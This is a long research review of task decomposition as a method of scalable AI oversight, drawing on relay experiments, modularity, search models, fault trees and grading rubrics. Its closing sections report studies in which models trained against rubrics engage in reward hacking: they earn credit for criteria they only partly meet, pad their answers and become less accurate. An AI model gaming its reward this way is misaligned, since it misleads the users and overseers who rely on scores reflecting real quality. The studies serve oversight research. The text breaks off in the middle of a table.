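Critics accept that a literal HCH, the imaginary tree, could find good splits by trying them all, but they doubt that a trained model could learn to imitate the result. Defenders are more hopeful that it could.

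Human experiments may not settle this disagreement. In Ought's relay experiment, people passed a programming problem along a chain, with poor results. These results count only slightly against defenders, who didn't expect small groups of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without extra help. Their reasoning is fair, but it makes the argument from scale hard to test, because everyone expects small trees to struggle, and a very large tree would exist only as a trained model answering questions that people can't check.

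So scale partly answers the objection. With enough labour, search could replace insight for questions where a good split is easy to recognise. For other questions, somebody still has to judge whether the split fits the whole task.

### How many tasks have to split well?

Some work clearly splits well. Production lines divide manufacturing into small jobs, and competitive markets coordinate firms that know little about one another. Sceptics of splitting as a general method of oversight accept this but argue that oversight needs much more, because the parts must split well at every level of the tree. A single part that nobody can split may spoil the result. If a task contains 1,000 parts that need further splitting, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them do is about 37%.

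Sceptics think that ordinary workplaces are full of such parts. A business owner who knows what a deal is meant to achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than one person who knows both, even though people have had centuries and strong financial reasons to find a better way of dividing the work. In engineering, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and the best solution to a problem with a chip may be to notice that the customer never needed the feature. Ten engineers who constantly explain things to each other can find these solutions, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each probably can't.

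These examples are informal, and companies differ from HCH in several ways. For one, employees have their own interests, while copies of the same person share a goal. Economists' theories of why organisations are inefficient rely heavily on conflicts of interest, so removing those conflicts could help a great deal. But people who agree on a goal may still lack information, like the well-meaning splitter who forgot about the drug interaction. In one shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic, housemates who trusted each other spent hours every week negotiating rules about walks and takeaway food. They eventually replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, so that everyone could weigh their own plans against the risk to the others.

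Reusable procedures are a stronger reason for hope, and one that sceptics partly accept. A company has to train every employee, but if the same model does every job in the tree, designers can work out a good procedure once and use it everywhere. A standing rule to ask about every pair of drugs would have caught the interaction. Like DoveScore's check on the order of events, such a rule covers only the kinds of mistake its designers expected. Still, a few experts with months to write the rule are better placed than Hugh, who has an hour. They would still need global judgment, but they could use it carefully and in advance.

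Sceptics also point out that organisations usually work less well as they grow. Defenders answer that a tree of 10³⁰ people could use methods that no human organisation has tried. The largest known organisations are so much smaller that there is little evidence for either prediction.

Whether almost every task must split well also depends on how people use the scheme. If developers could reliably recognise the tasks that don't split, they could leave those to other methods and trust the scheme with the rest. But recognising them again takes some understanding of the whole task.

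### Two ways to divide one program

Programmers often have to divide up large tasks. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program into modules, the parts that separate programmers write. The program reads lines of text, rotates each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. For example, the line "Check every part" also produces "every part Check" and "part Check every".

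The obvious division follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines, a second makes the rotations, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a controller runs the others in turn. Parnas thought most programmers would choose something close to this.

The alternative is to have each module hide a design decision from the others. For example, only the line-storage module deals with how the computer stores the text. All the other modules call it to get characters.

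Both divisions work, and the finished programs could even be identical. The difference appears when somebody changes a decision:

| Decision that may change | Modules affected if the division follows processing steps | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in the computer's main memory | All | One |
| Packing characters four to a unit of memory | All | One |
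| Making an index of the rotations instead of storing them in full | Three | One |
| Sorting everything before printing starts | At least two | One |

In the division by processing steps, a programmer can't fully understand the printing module without knowing something about reading, rotating and sorting. The people doing these jobs have to agree on complicated shared tables first, even though the jobs look separate. A person checking one small module with a clear purpose would therefore still need to understand more than that module.

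Parnas recommends starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and building a module around each one. Writing that list requires knowledge of the whole program and some idea of how it might change. A good programmer could write Parnas's example program in a week or two, yet Parnas, an expert, noticed a mistake in the better division only afterwards. It required the rotation module to deliver the rotations in a particular order, which nobody needed and which ruled out some simpler designs.

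The comparison is limited evidence because it covers one small program, and Parnas calls it a subjective judgment that the better division is easier to understand. But it shows that two working splits of the same task can require very different amounts of shared knowledge.

### The cost of finding the best division

The economist Herbert Simon described many complex systems as *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part but weak between parts. People can work on one part of such a system at a time and ignore the rest without losing much, but someone still has to discover where the parts begin and end.

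Marengo, Dosi and colleagues (2000), in *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations*, modelled this difficulty mathematically. A problem has *N* components, such as the parts of an aircraft design, and each component can be off or on. That makes 2ᴺ possible designs, which the model ranks from best to worst. Dividing the problem means sorting its components into blocks. Workers change one block at a time and keep the change if the whole design improves.

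Small blocks save a lot of work. With 12 components there are 4,096 designs. If the problem really consists of three separate blocks of four, workers need to try only 16 settings in each block, or 48 in total. But if the blocks are too small, the search can get stuck. One of the paper's examples has three components, with these payoffs:

| | Components 2 and 3 both off | Only one of them on | Both on |
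|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 off | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Component 1 on | 2 | −3 | 4 |

Suppose all three components start switched off and workers may change only one at a time. They switch on component 1, which raises the payoff from 1 to 2. Switching on either of the others would now lower it to −3, so they stop and never find the design worth 4. If one team controls components 2 and 3 together, it switches both on and reaches the best design.

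Marengo and colleagues give a procedure for finding the division with the smallest blocks that still leads to the best design from any starting point. It begins with every component in its own block, checks whether the best design is reachable from all the others, and merges blocks if it isn't. The splitter needs the full ranking of designs to run this procedure, and anyone with that ranking already knows the best design. Marengo and colleagues conclude that finding this division is computationally harder than solving the problem itself.

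They also prove that for every problem in the model, there is some way of describing the designs that lets workers find the best one by changing a single component at a time. The proof ranks all the designs and then labels them with binary numbers so that switching any digit from 0 to 1 gives a better design. Because this ranking already identifies the best design, the existence of a good split can mean little.

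When interactions are weak but spread across all the components, Marengo and colleagues' procedure typically finds that almost the whole problem has to stay in one block if the workers are to find the best design. Smaller blocks become possible if the workers will accept any of the best few designs. In the three-component example, changing one component at a time always ends at a design worth 2 or 4, which is good enough for anyone who would accept one of the top three. Accepting a near-best design is sensible for an aircraft manufacturer. It is less sensible for a question such as "Is this plan safe?", because a nearly right split may give the wrong answer.

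Marengo and colleagues simulated what happens when people guess how to divide a problem and then see how well the division works. They used 180 artificial problem-solvers and a problem with 12 components. Each solver used blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 components. On problems made of separate blocks of four, solvers with smaller blocks soon got stuck, and those with blocks of four found the best design quickly. Solvers that treated all 12 components as one block could also find it, but very slowly.

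The simulation then added competition by regularly replacing the worst solvers with copies of successful ones. Solvers with the correct block size usually took over when the problem could be divided. When it couldn't be divided at all, the only solvers able to find the best design from any starting point lost to solvers that split the problem too finely and quickly reached mediocre results. A developer who chooses between splits based on early results could also end up with one that is too fine.

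Dosi and Marengo (2005), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, draw a similar conclusion about economic institutions. If a problem's parts interact in complex ways, a decentralised institution is unlikely to produce the best solution, so even perfect competition can't select that solution. Nearly decomposable structures are, however, better at reaching good solutions quickly.

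The model doesn't prove that choosing a split is always as hard as solving the task. It concerns the best split, and people often have useful knowledge that the blind searchers in the simulation lack. But the searchers can test every change against the performance of the whole design, whereas people overseeing a task beyond human scale have no reliable score for the whole.

### A million correct steps with a split supplied in advance

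Finding a split is a different task from carrying one out. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly using a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

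In each call, the model received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion. It kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of any other.

Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is correct, *k* the required lead and *s* the number of moves. If errors are independent and all wrong answers to a move agree with each other, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

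(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With one error per thousand answers and a lead of three votes, this comes to about 99.9%. Without voting, the system would make about 1,000 mistakes. In practice, errors were not perfectly independent. One move took 18 votes because the model kept repeating the same mistake, but the correct answer still won.

This is strong evidence that voting can make a very long chain of small steps reliable. However, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the split themselves. Every prompt contained the same strategy: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. They say they take the definition of a step as given, and they call finding the best splits automatically an open question. They wanted to test whether models can execute a plan, separately from whether models can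 come up with one. A model could probably have done both for this famous puzzle, since this is the strategy models suggest most often when they aren't given one.

The strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same system could make more than two million moves exactly as instructed and leave the whole stack on the middle peg. Voting would confirm each move, because each would correctly answer the question in the prompt.

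Meyerson and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which models chose the splits. Some model calls proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, along with a rule for combining the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit problems right. So models can find and select splits for at least some tasks. But people worked out how to break up long multiplication centuries ago, and textbooks explain it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such split, or have one that would take too much computation to find. Both kinds of problem occur in Marengo and colleagues' model.

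## How well do people split tasks, and do they notice what a split leaves out?

MAKER could use a strategy that was already well known. People who oversee unfamiliar work have to invent a way to split it, and somebody has to notice if the split leaves something out. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, using programming puzzles, websites, film reviews and a car that won't start.

### Ten minutes per programmer

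Between September and November 2018, Ought had volunteers write programs in relay, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player worked on the problem for ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and a code editor. A new player who had seen none of the earlier work then took over for ten minutes, and the chain continued until someone computed the right answer.

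The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or 288 full turns. That might have been enough time for all 40 problems, since a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. But 15 of the problems had relay chains of five people or fewer, so they got at most 50 minutes of work each.

Some failures were close. On one problem, the players' answer was off by a hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made good progress, but one faulty line of code was never fixed, because each player's ten minutes was too short to understand such a large problem and also check the program for mistakes.

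One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. Finding a bug was harder to hand over, because it often required understanding both the problem and the program. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes and write out next steps, in effect splitting the task for whoever came next.

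The players were new to this way of working and might have improved with practice. Goldhaber, who led the project, thinks it is unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the poor results, and draws no firm conclusion about factored cognition. The relay also differed from a tree, in which people may have plenty of time for their own question but see almost nothing else. Relay players could see the whole problem and everyone's notes, and mainly lacked the time to take them in. Ought moved on to trees in 2019, using software called Mosaic that showed each user a single subtask.

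The relay is better evidence about short turns. People had to understand a problem before they could take a useful next step, and ten minutes often wasn't enough to understand the harder ones. Hugh faces the same difficulty in HCH, although he may have an hour.

### Online workers as splitters

On crowdsourcing websites, employers, known as requesters, pay many strangers to do small jobs. The requester normally decides how to split a task into these jobs. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, asked whether the workers could do this instead. Their system, Turkomatic, let workers divide a task into smaller ones, which other workers could solve or divide again. The requester could watch the plan develop, rewrite tasks, change solutions and request new ones.

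In two evaluations, workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful, and the results improved substantially when the requester stepped in. This fits the idea that whoever splits a task needs to understand the whole of it, since the requester knew what the finished work was for. But requesters could correct the solutions as well as the splits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the workers' difficulty came from bad splits. It also doesn't show how well specialists would have done with more time and a better briefing.

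Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied six online teams of capable workers (22 people in total) who built complex web projects by following a split that somebody else had fixed in advance. The fixed plans helped the teams coordinate, but in many cases they also stopped workers from changing course when the work didn't go as planned. Retelny and colleagues argue that all sufficiently complex work requires such changes, so this may be a basic limit of fixed workflows. Case studies can't measure how much better a more flexible team would have done, but they show that a reasonable split can become a bad one partway through the job.

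1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* lists changes that the researchers recommend for existing websites:

- Give workers a "panic button" to press when they think the task design needs to change.
- Let workers at later stages send a task back to an earlier stage.
- Hire project managers to watch over the workflow and respond to these alarms.
- Tell workers how the workflow is structured and what it assumes.

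The last item is hard to reconcile with factored cognition, which is meant to work with very little context. A panic button also helps only if someone suspects something is wrong, and a pharmacologist who sees only drug A has no reason to press it.

Other researchers gave up on fixed workflows for complex projects. They hired online experts into temporary organisations that could reorganise as the work went on, and these completed projects in product design, software and games. The division of labour succeeded, but people in such organisations can discuss the whole project, which the strictest forms of factored cognition don't allow.

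The right split also depends on what the designer wants from it. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which reviews 107 papers, sorts designs by their objectives and the tactics that serve them. A workflow for creative results, for example, may collect different answers from several people and let the user guide the process. A developer who wants a reliable check may need a very different workflow, even for the same task.

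### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Ought's next published experiment came closer to an oversight scheme. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could tell true claims about a text from false ones when each person judged only one step of the argument. The procedure was as follows:

1. An expert, here an Ought employee, read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false.
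2. The same expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review.
3. A second expert added quotations that undermined the steps.
4. Judges each rated a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with all its subclaims, assumed that the subclaims were true, and estimated how likely the main claim was.
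5. The procedure accepted the claim only if every step passed.

Ought also tried two simpler versions, one with no evidence and one in which quotations supported the main claim directly. It collected 2,722 judgments across all three versions, with at least four people rating each step.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
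| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The split arguments scored better than the 51% that rejecting every claim would have scored, and they let through only one false claim, so the procedure looks fairly sound, though far from complete. But Ought set a separate passing mark for each row after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances low. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and small changes to the rule changed the results a lot. Under a more ordinary rule, where a step passes if about three-quarters of its judges think it more likely true than not, the procedure accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

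Ought then looked at what had gone wrong in the nine false claims that got through. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim stated that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims, slightly shortened, were these:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
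- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Nothing on the list shows that the reviewer was excited about the politics, though the items seem to support that conclusion. The reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

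The judges of this step saw the whole list of subquestions. Ought asked them, in effect, whether correct answers to all of them would settle the main question. Adding that question as an extra subquestion can turn any invalid split into a valid one. The judges still missed the gap, so asking a panel this question doesn't guarantee that they will notice what a split leaves out, even when the task is a one-page film review.

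The opposing expert couldn't help much, because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation can't show that a link in the argument is missing. Quotations were also limited to 200 characters, while a review might run to 5,000. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as remarks across the review suggested, but no short passage made this clear. Ought estimates that claims like this one were more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. Ought recommends letting opponents write their own objections, which would probably have caught some of these errors.

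The people who wrote the claims and arguments also made errors, which contributed substantially to 8 of the procedure's 12 rejections of true claims. They knew what the experiment was for, had read the entire review, and could pick claims that suited a small tree. People splitting real tasks will rarely have these advantages. In six of the rejected cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a reviewer spends a paragraph retelling scenes with obvious affection but never calls the film good, so no single sentence proves much.

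Some of these problems look like fixable flaws in the set-up rather than limits of splitting itself, including the ban on written objections and the vague instructions to judges. Ought expected deeper trees to help with indirect evidence, but the experiment doesn't show that adding a level improves anything. The rise from 65% to 69% is too small to mean much with about 50 arguments, and some judges of the deeper trees also had more text to read. The overlooked gaps are harder to blame on the set-up, because they occurred in short lists that judges could read in full.

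### A car that won't start

Engineers have long used *fault trees* to estimate risk. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and those causes into further causes, until each one is simple enough to study. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that such analyses look objective but involve a good deal of judgment. Somebody has to decide how to structure the problem, which consequences to consider and how much each branch matters, and they do so by "relying on educated intuition".

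A 1978 study tested whether people notice when branches are missing. College students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start, and estimated how many of every 100 such failures had each cause. The full tree had six branches, covering the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh category called "all other problems". A second group saw the same tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and a third group saw it without the other three. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

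Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't make cars more reliable. If the second group had noticed what was missing, they would have moved all those delays into "all other problems". That category should have grown sixfold, but it only doubled:

| Cause, per 100 delays | Full tree | Pruned tree, if students had noticed the gap | Pruned tree, what students estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53 | 53 | about 85 |
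| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39 | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | about 15 |

Of the 39 delays whose branches had been removed from the diagram, students put only about seven under "all other problems". They assigned the rest to the branches they could see. A second study found the same thing, and also that people who saw a diagram with missing branches thought the car less likely to fail at all. So a short list of dangers hides the ones it leaves out and also makes the whole system look safer.

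A lack of knowledge about cars doesn't seem to be the main reason students missed the gaps. Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, and they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. This is the most worrying result for anyone who plans to have experts review a split. The mechanics certainly knew that ignition systems fail, but the diagram didn't bring that knowledge to mind when they needed it.

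Slovic and colleagues attribute the effect to *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Part of the effect may instead come from a more reasonable assumption, that a researcher's printed chart includes the main causes, which would lead people to keep "all other problems" small. If so, the participants were trusting the splitter, and an oversight scheme would rely on the same trust.

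Short turns, clumsy software and a lack of training could explain much of what happened in the relay, but they can't easily explain the mechanics' result. Nobody asked the mechanics to search for missing branches, though. They estimated percentages, and their estimate for one category revealed what they had overlooked. A mechanic asked only to find three things missing from the chart might well have found them. The experiment therefore shows that people often fail to notice gaps while doing something else. A judge who reads a list of subquestions in order to answer them is in the same position.

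Experts also tend to be overconfident. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%. A confident expert's approval of a list of subquestions is therefore weaker evidence that the list is complete than it seems.

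### How the wording of a list changes people's confidence

The fault tree is one case of a wider pattern, in which people's estimates depend on how finely someone has described the possibilities. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Let *s*(*H*) be the support for a hypothesis *H*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If the alternative is *A*, the judged probability of *H* is

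*P*(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*))

The important assumption is that a general description generally gets more support when it is *unpacked*, or replaced with a list of specific cases. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" refer to the same event, but the list reminds people of cases they might not have thought of. A hypothesis therefore seems more likely when it is unpacked and less likely when the alternative is unpacked.

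Suppose a doctor has to judge whether a patient on the two-drug plan will avoid lasting harm. The figures below are invented, and only the descriptions of the two outcomes change from row to row:

| How the question describes the outcomes | Support for no lasting harm | Support for lasting harm | Judged probability of no lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No lasting harm" or "lasting harm" | 6 | 4 | 60% |
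| Harm unpacked into harm from drug A, from drug B, from an interaction, or from anything else | 6 | 7 | 46% |
| No harm unpacked into no side effects, mild ones, or serious ones that doctors treat in time | 8 | 4 | 67% |

If the doctor approves any plan that seems more likely than not to avoid lasting harm, the choice of list decides whether she approves this one, even though every list covers all the possibilities and contains nothing false. A splitter who wants approval can describe the good outcomes in detail and group the dangers under one heading. Dietrich's results on choosing the agenda don't cover this kind of influence.

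The same formula gives a rough idea of what happened with the car. Suppose the students' support for each visible branch stayed the same when the other branches disappeared. On the scale of the full tree, the battery, fuel and other engine problems have a combined support of 53. For "all other problems" to get about 15% of the total, its support must be only about 9. Its support was 8 in the full tree, and it now also had to cover three branches that had a combined support of 39 when they were listed.

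Tversky and Koehler also report that the effect is stronger when people estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. In the fault-tree study, people estimated frequencies, as numbers of delays in every 100. A checker who gives a single probability that a plan is safe might therefore be even more sensitive to how the list describes the dangers, although the fault-tree study did not test this.

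The formula implies that the judged probabilities of *H* and its only alternative always add up to 100%. In later experiments, reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and they proposed an extended theory. The exact percentages in the example above therefore shouldn't be taken too seriously. The fault-tree result doesn't depend on the formula, since it came from comparing groups who had seen different diagrams.

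An obvious remedy is to list the dangers in as much detail as possible before anyone judges them. This helps when a real danger is missing, but it can also make a small risk look large, because people's estimates for specific possibilities, judged one at a time, often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Slovic and colleagues note that leading researchers on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, soon regretted mentioning its remote dangers in public. Discussion made hypothetical accidents easy to imagine, regardless of the evidence for them. Someone who wants a fair list therefore has to decide how finely to divide both the dangers and the reassuring outcomes, and can't work that out from the individual subquestions.

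## What happens when experts fix the split in advance, as in grading rubrics?

People who write a grading rubric have to decide how finely to divide quality before they see any of the work. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. A judge, often a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

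score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *w* is the number of points for a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The criteria are the leaves, the weighted sum recombines them, and whoever writes the rubric is the splitter.

Suppose someone writes, "I've just swallowed some bleach. What should I do?", and a doctor has prepared this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
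|---|---|
| Tells the person to call a poison centre or emergency services | 5 |
| Warns against trying to vomit | 3 |
| Recommends rinsing the mouth | 2 |

One answer recommends a glass of vinegar to neutralise the bleach, then gives all three pieces of advice in the table. It scores 10 out of 10, although bleach and vinegar together release poisonous chlorine gas. The doctor could subtract points for recommending vinegar, but an answer that recommends lemon juice would still get full marks. A criterion such as "Recommends nothing harmful" would cover both, but to mark it the judge would again have to make a global judgment of the answer.

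Another problem is that, under the weighted sum, an answer that only warns against vomiting and recommends rinsing the mouth earns 5 points, the same as one that only tells the person to get emergency help.

### How experts wrote two large sets of rubrics

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which an AI system has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper, writing all the code itself. Each of the 20 papers has a tree-shaped rubric. The top node covers whether the system reproduced the paper's core contributions, the next level might have one branch per contribution, and the splitting continues until an expert who knows the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest.

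Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's authors then checked it. The team had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Each rubric took several weeks and many tens of hours of work. Starace and colleagues report that rubric writers must understand the paper deeply and that it was hard to train other people to do the job well. They also report that the AI models they tried couldn't write reliable rubrics from start to finish. This is fairly direct evidence that choosing a good split takes global judgment, at least for this kind of task. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so the finding about them may no longer hold.

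The rubrics are supposed to be valid splits at every level of the tree, but Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes, and that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. They also chose the leaves partly to reward progress. A rubric could cover only results, since reproducing a paper's results is enough to replicate it, but theirs also give credit for writing the right code and running it. In the largest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are about whether some piece of code ran. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean the system reproduced half of the results.

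An expert needs tens of hours to mark one attempt, so a language model does it instead, for about $66. The model marks one leaf of the rubric at a time, using the paper and nearby parts of the rubric as context. Compared with human marks on partial reproductions of five papers, its F1 score was 0.83 overall, 0.94 on leaves about results and 0.72 on leaves about code. The comparison treats the human marks as correct, so it doesn't show how often two experts would agree.

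HealthBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, grades answers in conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Some criteria subtract points for bad behaviour. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. One of these is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

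Physicians also marked answers against the consensus criteria, and their disagreements show that even experts can find a small question hard to answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks. When several physicians marked the same answer on the same criterion, they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case, and disagreement was more common when the conversation left out important context.

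*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, the model OpenAI used as a judge, agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician agreed with colleagues in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

This kind of agreement is evidence only about the leaves. Evidence about the lists themselves is rarer, but Zheng, Li and colleagues provide some from a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria per case. They asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark the answers. On average, the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria. The physicians may have written carelessly or briefly, and the benchmark leaves out cases that AI models found easy. But the result also suggests that the lists describe a much more exhaustive answer than a competent doctor would normally give.

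Writing these lists takes experts a long time. Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours on each case in the Chinese benchmark, about 30,000 hours altogether, and checking took another 2 to 4 hours per case.

The points assigned to each criterion are another source of doubt. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark based on medical guidelines, criticises HealthBench for not explaining why one criterion should count for more than another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, in which seven of 14 clinicians wrote criteria, three checked the evidence behind them and two settled disputes. Its weights reflect clinical importance and the harm an error could do.

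### Training a model against the rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models, replacing human ratings with a judge's rubric scores. Even if the model never sees the rubric, it gradually learns what earns points.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way on medicine and science. For most of their experiments, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually working from a reference answer. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall marks from 1 to 10. In a further experiment, they trained on some of HealthBench's questions and tested on 1,000 others:

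| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and a model given a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those of human experts. But HealthBench is a set of rubrics, so a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics in general will do well on it. The model trained on rubrics also improved on a multiple-choice science test, which is harder to explain that way. In all three rubric rows of the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up separate marks.

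*Reward hacking* is when a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked whether higher rubric scores mean better answers. They trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and had three leading AI models check the results.

With the weak judge, much of the apparent progress was false. Of the criteria the medical model newly got credit for, all three checkers rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. In about a third of all the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for an answer that met only one. Splitting these criteria in two would make them easier to mark, but the model could then earn points for the easier half alone.

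With the strong judge, the rate of wrong credits in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%. But the answers still got worse. When the three checkers compared answers from before and after training using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their marks, on scales from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

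| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

When marking without the rubric, the checkers were told to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which probably made the result look somewhat worse. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain this way.

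During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight was for including something and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. An expert who can list the facts an answer should contain still can't list every way it might mislead. HealthBench is more balanced, with about 22.5% of its weight on correctness and things to avoid.

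### Is the problem the list or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. It reports training a small model on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' consensus criteria (appropriateness), which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

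A weighted sum adds points for each criterion separately, so a model can raise its score with the least effort by meeting the easiest criteria. To test this, the researchers edited answers from the untrained model and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

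They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the marks combined. In one version, they put related criteria into groups, and a group earned points only if the answer met all of its criteria. If the bleach rubric were one such group, advice to rinse the mouth would earn nothing unless the answer also told the person to get help and warned against vomiting. Suppose a model includes each of those other two pieces of advice half the time, independently. Learning to mention rinsing would then earn it a quarter of the group's points on average. They also tested rewritten groups that ended with a "failure clause", a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

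| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
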